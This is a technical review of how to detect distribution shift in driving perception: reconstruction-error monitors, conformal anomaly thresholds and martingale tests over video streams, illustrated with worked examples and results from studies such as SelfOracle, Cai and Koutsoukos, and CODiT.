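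KITTI shows that PSNR can also be a poor guide to segmentation accuracy. The BDD100K-trained network scores 44.1% on KITTI and 43.9% on the Cityscapes validation images, but PSNR is 3 dB lower on KITTI. An engineer who used PSNR to predict accuracy would wrongly expect the network to do worse on KITTI. KITTI's images have a different shape and resolution, which may make them harder to reconstruct without making them much harder to segment.

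#### Comparing histograms

Löhdefink and colleagues consider single images too variable to judge, so their final measure compares batches. They store a histogram of the PSNR values of the training images and compare it with a histogram for new images, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average movement that turns one histogram into the other:

$$DM = \min_f \sum_{\mu,\nu} f_{\mu\nu}\,|\mu-\nu|$$

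Here $f_{\mu\nu}$ is the share of images that move from PSNR value $\mu$ to value $\nu$. Suppose half of the training images have a PSNR of 26 dB and half have 30 dB, while all the new images have 28 dB. Both sets average 28 dB, but every image has to move by 2 dB, so the distance is 2 dB.

In the published tests, comparing average PSNR would have raised the same alarms as comparing the histograms. For all eight pairs of training set and test set, the earth mover's distance between the histograms equals the difference in average PSNR to within 0.01 dB.

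The proposed threshold is twice the distance between the training and validation images, which gives 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 1.02 dB for BDD100K. The Cityscapes-trained monitor flags BDD100K and KITTI. The BDD100K-trained monitor flags KITTI, at a distance of 3.77 dB, but accepts the Cityscapes validation images, at 0.74 dB. The method needs a batch of images, so it suits developers checking a fleet's recordings better than a vehicle that must react to a sudden change.

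### Strange frames that are easy to copy

The two-pixel autoencoder from the earlier example copies (40, 40) perfectly, even if no training image was nearly that bright. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders of any size have this weakness. Training fits a flat surface to the data, and the reconstruction error measures only an input's distance from that surface. The autoencoder therefore reproduces every point on the surface exactly, no matter how far the point is from the training examples.

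An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct novel inputs that fall between groups of training frames. In the earlier example, city frames centre on (7, 2) and motorway frames on (2, 7). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the line through both centres, so it reconstructs the midpoint (4.5, 4.5) without error, although no training frame resembled it. Bouman and Heskes observed both effects in small non-linear networks as well. Engineers still have no reliable way to predict when this will happen, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes the conditions under which autoencoders detect anomalies reliably as insufficiently understood.

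#### Fog

Foggy images may be easy to reconstruct because fog removes detail. Suppose an autoencoder stores only the average of two neighbouring pixels. It reconstructs (100, 140) as (120, 120), with a mean squared error of 400. If fog brightens the scene and halves the contrast, the pixels become (150, 170) and the reconstruction becomes (160, 160), with an error of 100. The foggy frame therefore gets a lower novelty score than the clear one.

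In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) found that a related method, which predicts video frames, had considerably higher squared error in finely detailed parts of the image.

In simulation, however, Hussain and colleagues report that dense fog pushed the error above their threshold. Their autoencoder was trained on only three tracks, so it may have raised the error by filling in trees and hills hidden by the fog. An autoencoder trained on many cities can't memorize the scenery and may reproduce the fog accurately, which would keep the error low. Engineers should therefore measure the error on real foggy images before relying on it.

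#### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have a similar problem. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, so a monitor can add noise to a frame, let the model clean it and measure how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show mathematically why this error can be lower for novel images. For an ideal denoiser trained on ordinary images, the gap between the average errors on novel and ordinary images has two parts:

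$$\Delta = (B_{\text{novel}} - B_{\text{ordinary}}) + M$$

Each $B$ is the error that remains with the best possible denoiser for that kind of image. $M$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on novel images, and is never negative. Suppose the best denoisers leave an error of 10 on ordinary, detailed street scenes and 3 on novel, foggy ones, and the mismatch adds 4. The foggy images then have an average error of 7, so the monitor wrongly ranks them as less novel than the ordinary ones.

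Javid and colleagues add a second score taken from the diffusion model's activations. They change the noisy image slightly in random directions and measure how strongly one internal layer responds. To choose the layer without any examples of shift, they test which one best separates ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies. The combined method raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest rival and ran more than 30 times faster. Their examples include a model trained on faces and tested on house numbers. A driving team would have to check that a layer chosen this way also responds to fog. *Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) applies diffusion models to off-road vehicle navigation.

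#### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, corrects a variational autoencoder's score for images that are easy to copy. For each new image, the monitor refits the encoder to that image alone while the decoder stays fixed, and measures how much the training objective improves:

$$LR(x) = J(x, q_{\text{trained}}) - \min_{q} J(x, q)$$

For a familiar image, the trained encoder already finds nearly the best code, so refitting the code helps little. For an unfamiliar image, refitting should help more. A smooth image makes both terms of the difference small, so smoothness alone doesn't determine the difference. Each frame requires many optimization steps, which is a drawback for use in a vehicle.

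### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

Pixel error gives the same weight to a cloud and a pedestrian. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, instead feed both the original image and the autoencoder's reconstruction to the perception network. If the two outputs differ, the monitor raises an alarm.

In one test on handwritten digits, an autoencoder and a classifier were trained on seven of the ten digits, and the other three served as novel images. Using pixel error, a standard autoencoder missed 83 of 100 novel digits because it could copy them almost as well as the familiar ones. Reducing the middle layer from 50 neurons to seven, one per known class, and adjusting the other layers cut the misses to 8. Comparing the classifier's outputs then reduced the misses to zero, but false alarms rose from 8% to 20%.

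The classifier alone does fairly well on this task. When the researchers treated every image with less than 99% confidence as novel, it missed 14 of the 100 novel digits, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. However, it accepted 69 of 100 images of letters, all of which the output comparison caught.

Reconstruction error would be harder to use on street scenes. A driving monitor could compare the segmentation of a frame with that of its reconstruction, but it would have to run the perception network twice. The monitor could also raise false alarms in ordinary traffic when distant pedestrians and traffic lights disappear in a blurry reconstruction.

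Rausch and colleagues developed their check for a monitoring concept called the dependability cage. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports a trial of an anomaly monitor from this concept on a Volkswagen ID.3. A person lying in the road set off an alarm and an emergency stop. In a second round, when the scene counted as known, the monitor raised no alarm. This is correct behaviour for a novelty detector, but the perception network must then recognize the person by itself.

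#### Saliency maps

Another way to ignore clouds is to reconstruct only what the driving network uses. In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) first compute a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contribute most to the steering output. On a normal road, it tends to mark the edges of the lane. They then train the autoencoder on these maps, so their monitor, unlike SelfOracle, depends on the driving network's internal activations.

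They also replace squared error with structural similarity, which compares small patches $x$ and $y$ of the original and the copy:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_x m_y + a}{m_x^2 + m_y^2 + a}\cdot\frac{2\,v_{xy} + b}{v_x + v_y + b}$$

Here $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are their variances, $v_{xy}$ is their covariance, and the constants $a$ and $b$ prevent division by zero. A perfect copy scores 1. In one example, a noisy copy of an image and a brightened copy had nearly the same squared error (91.7 and 90.6), but their structural similarity scores were 0.64 and 0.98.

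Chen and colleagues trained the system on real drives in California and tested it on images from a model car on an indoor track. Average similarity was about 0.7 for new road images and almost zero for indoor ones, and the monitor flagged all 500 indoor images. The two groups were harder to separate using squared error on the original images. In a second test with noise added to road images, structural similarity separated the noisy images from the clean ones, but squared error did not.

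An indoor track is an easy shift to detect, so these results don't show how well the monitor would perform in a new city. The low sensitivity to brightness could also be a disadvantage at dusk, unless the darkness changes the saliency map itself.

### Predicting the next frame

Bolte and colleagues look for surprises in video by using a network to predict each frame from the preceding ones and computing a score from the difference between the prediction and the actual frame. They count only errors on pixels that a segmentation network labels as people or vehicles, and give more weight to errors near the bottom of the image, where objects are usually closer. To reduce the influence of fine detail, they blur both images before comparing them.

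They tried this on three Cityscapes demonstration videos, training on two and testing on the third. In the video they show, the score peaked when a pedestrian suddenly crossed the road in a bend. An oncoming car and an overtaking manoeuvre also stood out. No labelled set of such events existed at the time, so the paper reports no detection or false alarm rates.

This score suits sudden events better than lasting shifts. After a minute of steady fog, the next foggy frame is easy to predict from the last one. A network trained only on clear weather may still make larger errors in rain, and SelfOracle's LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.915 in the simulator. But the weather there kept changing, so the result is weak evidence about constant conditions.

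World models extend frame prediction by learning how an environment changes over time, often in response to the vehicle's own actions. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains how existing detection methods could use world models. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) still described a driving study of this idea as conceptual.

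*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) predicts a robot's next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. It divides the prediction error by the uncertainty, averages the result over several steps and measures its Mahalanobis distance from normal operation. In a camera monitor, dividing by the uncertainty could stop leaves and other fine textures from dominating the score, because the model would predict high uncertainty there. But AWARE predicts a robot's motion, and predicting full camera frames is much harder.

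### Lidar scans

There is very little evidence on using reconstruction error to detect novelty in whole lidar scans. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) notes that research on general lidar anomalies is limited, although many studies examine how rain and fog degrade the sensor. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) detects individual points caused by bad weather, but it doesn't use reconstruction or score whole scans.

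An engineer could convert each lidar scan into an image of distances and train an autoencoder on those images. Rain and fog could affect the reconstruction error in two opposite ways. They scatter the laser light and create random points, which are hard to reconstruct and should raise the error. They also weaken the signal, so distant objects may return no points, and the emptier scan could be easier to reconstruct. Only a test on real scans could determine which effect is stronger.

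## Setting the alarm threshold from ordinary driving

A shift score needs a threshold before it can set off an alarm, and engineers usually choose alarm thresholds by hand (*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, 2026). Inductive conformal anomaly detection instead calculates the threshold from ordinary driving frames alone. It works with any score and gives the alarm a stated false alarm rate.

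### The conformal p-value

Engineers first train the monitor and fix it. They then score $n$ calibration frames that played no part in the training. In operation, the monitor compares each new frame's score $s$ with the calibration scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and computes a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : s_i \ge s \,\}}{n+1}$$

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains this formula and its guarantee. A low p-value means few calibration frames looked as unfamiliar as the new one. If four of 999 calibration frames have higher scores than the new frame, then p = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005.

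The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most ε, the false alarm rate the engineers chose. The example frame sets off an alarm at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.001. With 999 calibration frames and ε = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the new score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score, so it can use that score as the threshold instead of computing p for each frame.

An ordinary frame triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. If the new frame and the 999 calibration frames come from the same source in no particular order, the new frame is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any distribution of scores.

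The score can also fail to separate shifted frames from ordinary ones. A monitor that scored frames at random would still have a false alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of the shifted frames. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that calibration on ordinary data doesn't guarantee that a detector rejects anything unfamiliar.

The guarantee assumes that the n + 1 frames are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Frames drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

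Some researchers leave out the 1 in the formula. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) did so in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they calibrated a monitor for a simulated emergency braking system with 2,040 images. Without the 1, an image that scores higher than all 2,040 gets a p-value of zero and counts as an anomaly however small ε is. About one ordinary image in 2,041 will score this high, so the false alarm rate of a single p-value can't fall below about 0.05%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which sets thresholds for a robot from ordinary runs alone, also leaves out the 1 and treats its error rate as approximate.

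### How many calibration frames are needed

The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), for a frame that outscores the whole calibration set. The monitor can raise an alarm only if this value is at most ε, so

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1$$

With fewer frames, the monitor would never raise an alarm. The table assumes ten frames a second.

| False alarm rate per frame | Average time between false alarms | Minimum calibration frames |
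|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds | 19 |
| 1% | 10 seconds | 99 |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 999 |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 hour | 35,999 |

With the minimum number of calibration frames, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so it depends on a single frame. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. The real false alarm rate varies around the target from one set to another, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down.

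With 35,999 frames and a target of one false alarm an hour, ℓ is 1. The real false alarm rate then has a 13.5% chance of being more than twice the target. Using ten times as many frames lowers this chance to about 0.5%.

Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values by raising them enough to be valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration frames, the simplest version of this correction raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. For one false alarm an hour, it would raise the minimum number of calibration frames from 35,999 to about 166,000.

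### Holding out whole drives

An hour of video contains 36,000 frames, but these don't meet the requirement because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Their order is highly informative, since each frame's score is usually close to the previous frame's.

Suppose engineers calibrate with 20 drives of 1,800 frames each and, in the extreme case, all frames of a drive have the same score. The 36,000 scores then have only 20 different values. A new drive has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring above all of them, and if it does, all its frames set off false alarms. The average false alarm rate is therefore 4.8%, about 1,700 times the target of 1 in 36,000. Scores in real video vary within a drive, and *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a proof that a weaker form of the guarantee holds under many kinds of dependence.

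Engineers should therefore hold out whole drives for calibration. If they instead split frames at random between training and calibration, many calibration frames would have near copies in the training set, so their scores and the threshold set from them would be too low.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) goes further and takes only one short window of video from each calibration drive. This makes the windows independent but leaves very few. Its simulated weather test had 13 calibration drives, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/14, or about 0.07, which is too high for even a 5% false alarm rate. CODiT gets lower p-values by combining 20 of them for each window, although all 20 come from the same 13 drives.

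In another test, Kaur and colleagues used about 862 overlapping windows from 34 drives. The average false alarm rate stayed close to the target, but the lowest target they tried was 5%. Thirty-four drives are roughly enough for a 5% target even if all the windows from a drive are alike, so the test doesn't show that overlapping windows would work for a target of one false alarm an hour.

#### One score per drive

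Another option is to score every frame but keep only the highest score from each calibration drive. A drive contains a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Setting the threshold from these maxima therefore limits the chance of any false alarm during a new drive, however strongly its frames depend on each other.

Setting the threshold from the highest score in each drive takes far fewer drives than using one frame per drive. Limiting false alarms to 10% of one-hour drives takes at least nine one-hour calibration drives. Using one frame per drive, a limit of one false alarm per 36,000 frames would take 35,999 drives. But with nine drives, the threshold is the highest score in all nine hours, so one odd frame, such as a burst of sunlight at the end of a tunnel, could raise it so far that the monitor misses real fog.

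The guarantee also depends on drive length. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves such a guarantee for robots, but only for new runs no longer than the length used in calibration. If the threshold were set from 20-minute drives, the guarantee would not cover a two-hour drive.

Recent conformal work on driving mostly calibrates quantities other than shift scores. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates how far a planner overestimates the car's clearance from other road users. Chang and Ahmed used 150 recorded drives for calibration and 150 for testing. With a 90% target, their lower limit on the clearance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of the test drives. This supports calibrating by drive, but they evaluated only one moment in each drive, so they didn't test whether taking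 the maximum works over a long stretch of video.

### Night, rain and other conditions

A threshold can meet its target false alarm rate on average and still produce a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose the training and calibration data are 90% day and 10% night, and the designers count both as ordinary. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate could raise alarms on 0.2% of the day frames and 8.2% of the night frames. At ten frames a second, that is on average one false alarm every 50 seconds by day and one every 1.2 seconds at night.

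Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found a similar problem when calibrating an object detector. They chose the confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each condition kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%. On BDD100K, with a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the limit, but the detector then reported 43 to 117 false objects per image.

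The equivalent for a shift monitor is to compare night frames only with night calibration frames, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), the guarantee then holds in each condition, provided that the data within it are exchangeable. However, the monitor becomes less sensitive at night, because a higher threshold also lets weaker shifts pass.

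Calibrating each condition separately also takes more data. Limiting false alarms to one an hour in each of four conditions requires at least 4 × 35,999 = 143,996 exchangeable frames, and engineers may struggle to collect enough drives on snowy nights. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration samples per class for stable results. With 1,000 frames per condition, a shift monitor could achieve at best one false alarm every 100 seconds.

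Small calibration sets can give uneven results. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated three cities separately, with 50 drives each, the safety correction to the simplest clearance estimate was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. At their 10% error rate, the fifth-largest of 50 errors determines the correction, so a few unusual drives can change it a lot. Engineers therefore can't keep splitting the data into ever narrower conditions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) explains that even with plenty of data, a precise guarantee for each individual input is usually impossible.

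The vehicle must also know which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably identify fog from camera images alone. A dirty lens might also make a day frame look like night, causing the shift monitor to apply the more lenient night threshold. The clock and the rain sensor would be safer ways to identify the condition.

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration scores instead of splitting them. For example, if night driving will rise from 10% to 50% in winter, each night frame gets a weight of 5 and each day frame a weight of 0.56. Without reweighting, the false alarm rate in the day-and-night example would rise from 1% to 4.2%. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that reweighting can't correct for conditions missing from the calibration set, and that it becomes unstable when a few frames have most of the total weight.

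### Thresholds when the shift was not foreseen

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms only while driving remains ordinary, because it assumes exchangeability, which a shift breaks. The monitor should detect such shifts, and it can do so even if engineers did not foresee them. But it detects a shift only if the score rises above the threshold, and the guarantee does not ensure that it will.

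Fitting a parametric curve to ordinary scores, as SelfOracle does, has the same advantage and needs less data. The curve extends beyond the highest calibration score, so engineers can use a few hundred frames to estimate a threshold for one false alarm an hour. But they can't use those frames to check whether the curve is accurate at scores that high.

Suppose engineers fit a normal distribution, which puts this threshold 4.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about one ordinary frame in 600 exceeds the threshold, and the monitor raises a false alarm about once a minute. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe fitting a more flexible curve, which avoids this assumption about shape but also gives up the conformal guarantee.

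Tuning the threshold on known shifted data is riskier when the next shift is different, because good results on one shift are weak evidence of good results on another. Suppose 99% of ordinary frames score below 0.10 and all heavy-rain frames score above 0.40. A threshold of 0.25 separates the rain frames from almost all ordinary frames. If a dirty lens later produces scores around 0.15, the tuned monitor misses it, while a conformal threshold of 0.10 catches it. Tuning is still useful if rain is the main concern, because the higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

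A monitor that uses conformal p-values can still depend on known shifts. Cai and Koutsoukos fed their p-values into a second detector that accumulates evidence, then chose its settings to keep the average detection delay below 25 frames. They tested the monitor on 200 simulated episodes, 92 with heavy rain and 108 ordinary. It missed none of the rainy episodes and raised false alarms in between zero and two of the ordinary ones, depending on the settings. These results are good, but the conformal guarantee no longer determines the final false alarm rate, and the delay may be longer for another kind of shift.

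*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates one threshold on a robot's successful runs and another on its known failures. It also warns that old thresholds may stop fitting as the surroundings change or the hardware wears out.

#### Thresholds that adjust themselves

One response to such changes is to let the threshold move during operation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule:

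$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(a_t - \varepsilon)$$

Here $q_t$ is the threshold at frame $t$, $a_t$ is 1 if the frame sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each alarm raises the threshold, and each quiet frame lowers it slightly. If the threshold stays within a limited range, the alarm rate settles at ε for any sequence of scores.

This makes the monitor adapt to the shifts it should report. Suppose fog raises every score by 0.10 and $\eta$ is 0.01. The fog causes 0.10/0.01 = 10 extra alarms in total, and then the alarm rate returns to normal even if the fog persists.

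A slow change is even harder to notice. If a clouding lens raises the score by 0.00001 per frame, or 0.36 an hour, the alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.1% when the threshold updates during the drive. A fixed threshold would produce more and more alarms as the lens got worse. Engineers can still update a fixed threshold between drives, after checking that the new calibration frames show ordinary driving.

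## Combining scores across a video stream

A monitor that checks ten frames a second, with a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. Low sun, spray from a lorry or an unusual billboard can make one ordinary frame look strange, but fog makes every frame look strange for as long as it lasts. If frames were independent, three ordinary frames in a row would all have conformal p-values of 0.01 or less only one time in a million, so a run of strange frames would be far stronger evidence of a shift than a single one.

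Waiting for a run of anomalous frames before raising an alarm leaves less time to react. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second, so at 10 frames per second, waiting for ten extra frames lets it drive about 28 metres further into fog before the alarm.

The simplest way to combine scores is to average the most recent ones, as SelfOracle does. Suppose ordinary frames score 0.04, the threshold is 0.10 and the monitor averages ten frames. One frame at 0.20 raises the average only to 0.056. If a dirty lens raises every score to 0.20, the average crosses the threshold on the fourth affected frame. But a single frame at 0.70 also pushes the average over the threshold, because one extreme score can raise it as much as several moderately high ones. A monitor can also learn how to combine scores, although TRIM gained little from this.

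### The power martingale

A martingale test multiplies evidence instead of averaging it. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes the test as a game in which a player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on a series of events without ever risking bankruptcy. In a shift monitor, the bet is that the next p-value will be small. The power martingale is the capital after $n$ frames:

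$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the p-value of frame $i$, and ε, which denoted the false alarm rate earlier, is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the player bets. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three frames at 0.01 multiply the capital by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and an ordinary frame at 0.5 reduces that factor to 88.

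The game is fair if the frames are ordinary and independent. Their p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. Ville's inequality limits how often a player can get rich in a fair game:

$$P(M_n \ge C \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

The capital therefore reaches 125 in at most 0.8% of ordinary drives, however long they are. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that the evidence is valid at any stopping time, so a monitor may check the capital after every frame. By contrast, a fixed threshold on single frames will cause a false alarm if the drive is long enough.

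Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing ε by averaging the martingale over all values from 0 to 1. For the three frames with p-values of 0.01, the average is about 165. Their p-value formula omits the added 1, which is needed because a p-value of zero would make the martingale infinite.

A long ordinary drive can delay later detection. With ε = 0.5, the capital shrinks by about 18% in a typical frame, so after a minute it is around 10⁻⁵⁰. If fog then multiplies it by 5 in every frame, the capital takes 72 frames, or about seven seconds, just to return to 1. The mixture loses less because bets with ε near 1 are very small. Designers can also reset the capital regularly or count only recent frames, but then the bound no longer covers the whole drive.

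### Counting the same evidence three times

Ville's inequality applies only if the earlier frames don't help predict the next p-value. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), conformal p-values are independent when the data are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not exchangeable.

Suppose a car stops behind a lorry with a strange picture on its doors, and three nearly identical frames each get a p-value of 0.01. Together they contain about as much evidence as one frame, which would raise the capital to 5, but the martingale multiplies by 5 for each frame and reaches 125. If every scene supplied three identical frames, 1% of ordinary scenes would reach 125 from a fresh start, although the bound for an entire drive is 0.8%. With ten identical frames per scene, a p-value of 0.095 would be enough to reach 125, so nearly one ordinary scene in ten would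 do so.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured this effect in time-series forecasting. Each of their scores covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next score. They simulated 60 runs in which nothing changed and set the test to allow false alarms in at most 5% of runs. The test raised a false alarm in two or three runs when every score used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Using only scores 96 steps apart restored the 5% guarantee in their idealized setup, where the forecaster was already correct.

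A driving monitor could likewise use only frames far enough apart to show different scenes, but with a gap of two seconds, collecting three frames takes four seconds. Engineers can instead calibrate by drive, as with single-frame scores, and set the threshold from the highest capital in each held-out drive.

### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested two martingale monitors on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second decides how hard to brake. The car should stop 1 to 3 metres short.

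The first network's 8,160 training images had rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In the tests, the rain grew by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame for several seconds, and an episode counted as shifted if the rain passed 20. The rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one shifted episode, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle in front.

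The two monitors combine evidence differently:

- The variational autoencoder reconstructs each frame N times from random codes. The N squared errors give N p-values, which the monitor combines in a mixture martingale. It then adds up the logarithms of these martingales over time, subtracts a fixed amount per frame and never lets the sum fall below zero.
- The support-vector data description (SVDD) monitor uses a network that learned to map ordinary images close to a central point. The squared distance from that point gives one p-value per frame, and the martingale covers the last N frames.

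The table shows the false alarms in the 108 ordinary episodes for each setting, along with the average delay in frames from the moment the rain passed 20. Neither monitor missed a shifted episode. The camera delivered 20 frames a second.

| N | Threshold setting | Autoencoder, false alarms | Autoencoder, delay | SVDD, false alarms | SVDD, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More sensitive | 2 | 17.9 | 2 | 15.1 |
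| 5 | Less sensitive | 0 | 19.8 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 10 | More sensitive | 0 | 18.7 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | Less sensitive | 0 | 19.3 | 0 | 17.8 |
| 20 | More sensitive | 2 | 17.6 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 20 | Less sensitive | 0 | 18.5 | 0 | 13.3 |

The delay is under 20 frames, or one second, in 11 of the 12 settings. At the starting speed, a car covers 25 to 28 metres in one second, a quarter of the distance to the obstacle.

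Surprisingly, the longest SVDD window gave the shortest delay. The less sensitive thresholds on the logarithm of the martingale were 9 for the five-frame window and 17 for the twenty-frame window. To reach its threshold, the five-frame window needs an average of 1.8 per frame, and the twenty-frame window needs only 0.85. When rain builds up slowly, many weakly odd frames arrive before any very odd ones, so the longer window can reach its threshold sooner.

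The results also show that Ville's bound fails badly on video. The threshold, a logarithm of 16, corresponds to a capital of about 9 million. If the frames were independent and each episode lasted about seven seconds, the chance of any false alarm in all 108 episodes would be roughly 0.2%. A false alarm occurred anyway, most likely because the frames repeated the same evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale over the whole video would keep growing even in ordinary driving. They assume that frames within a short window are exchangeable, which is doubtful at 20 frames a second.

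The autoencoder has the same weakness within a single frame. Its N reconstructions all start from one image, so an odd but harmless image lowers all N p-values. This happened in an ordinary episode when the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly. The SVDD monitor reacted less because its window also included frames without the sign.

The autoencoder is also slow. It takes about 19 milliseconds per frame with N = 5 and 75 milliseconds with N = 20, which is too slow for a stream where a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. SVDD takes about 2 milliseconds for any window length. It looks like the better choice here, although 108 seven-second episodes contain less than 13 minutes of ordinary driving.

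#### Using the network's output as well

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, try to detect shifts that affect the output more than the image's appearance. Their variational autoencoder for regression estimates the distance to the obstacle and links its encoding of the image to that estimate. An encoding that is normal for a car 5 metres away can therefore be unusual for one 40 metres away. A variant gives more weight to reconstruction errors at the pixels that most influence the distance estimate.

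They used the same braking simulation, with 50 episodes per condition. Both versions detected every episode with heavy rain and every episode with a lead car twice the normal size. In the harder test, the training data excluded all distances between 15 and 45 metres. The unweighted version missed 11 to 14 of these 50 episodes, while the weighted one missed 2 or 3. But weighting caused 3 or 4 false alarms in 50 ordinary episodes, while the unweighted version had none. Near the end of an approach, the lead car fills more of the image, so more pixels count towards the score.

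Cai and colleagues concede that using the output did not significantly improve on methods that use only the input. The rain test was also easier than the previous one, because it used rain levels between 30 and 100 instead of raising the level slowly past 20.

### Scoring the order of frames with CODiT

If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same image of an ordinary street, every frame looks familiar and no combination of single-frame scores will reveal the fault. CODiT, the method of Kaur and colleagues, therefore scores a window of 16 frames as a unit:

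1. Choose one of five changes at random: play the window at double speed, shuffle it, reverse it, reverse only its second half, or leave it alone.
2. Ask a network trained on ordinary driving which change was made.
3. Use the network's error as the shift score and convert it to a p-value.
4. Repeat this 20 times and combine the p-values.

The network can detect when the frames in a window of ordinary traffic have been reversed because it has learned how such traffic moves. It should do worse when the motion is unfamiliar. In a frozen video, reversing the frames changes nothing, so the network can do no better than chance.

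CODiT combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which multiplies them and calculates how often independent p-values would give a product $t$ that small:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = t \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}$$

Two independent p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, which gives a combined p-value of 0.0175. The proof of CODiT's false alarm limit treats its 20 p-values as independent because CODiT draws the changes independently. But all 20 come from the same window, so an unusual but in-distribution window can lower them together.

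Kaur and colleagues recorded 27 ordinary drives in CARLA and used image-editing software to add weather effects or darkness that gradually intensified. They compared CODiT with three other monitors: the autoencoder of Cai and Koutsoukos, a β-VAE (another autoencoder) that scores a frame's code, and a monitor that uses optical flow, the motion between neighbouring frames. The table shows AUROC.

| Shift | Autoencoder error | β-VAE code | Optical flow | CODiT |
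|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Night | 0.509 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.989 |

The autoencoder performs close to chance, although it missed nothing in its own rain test. Fog and darkness can make an image easier to reconstruct, which may explain part of the difference.

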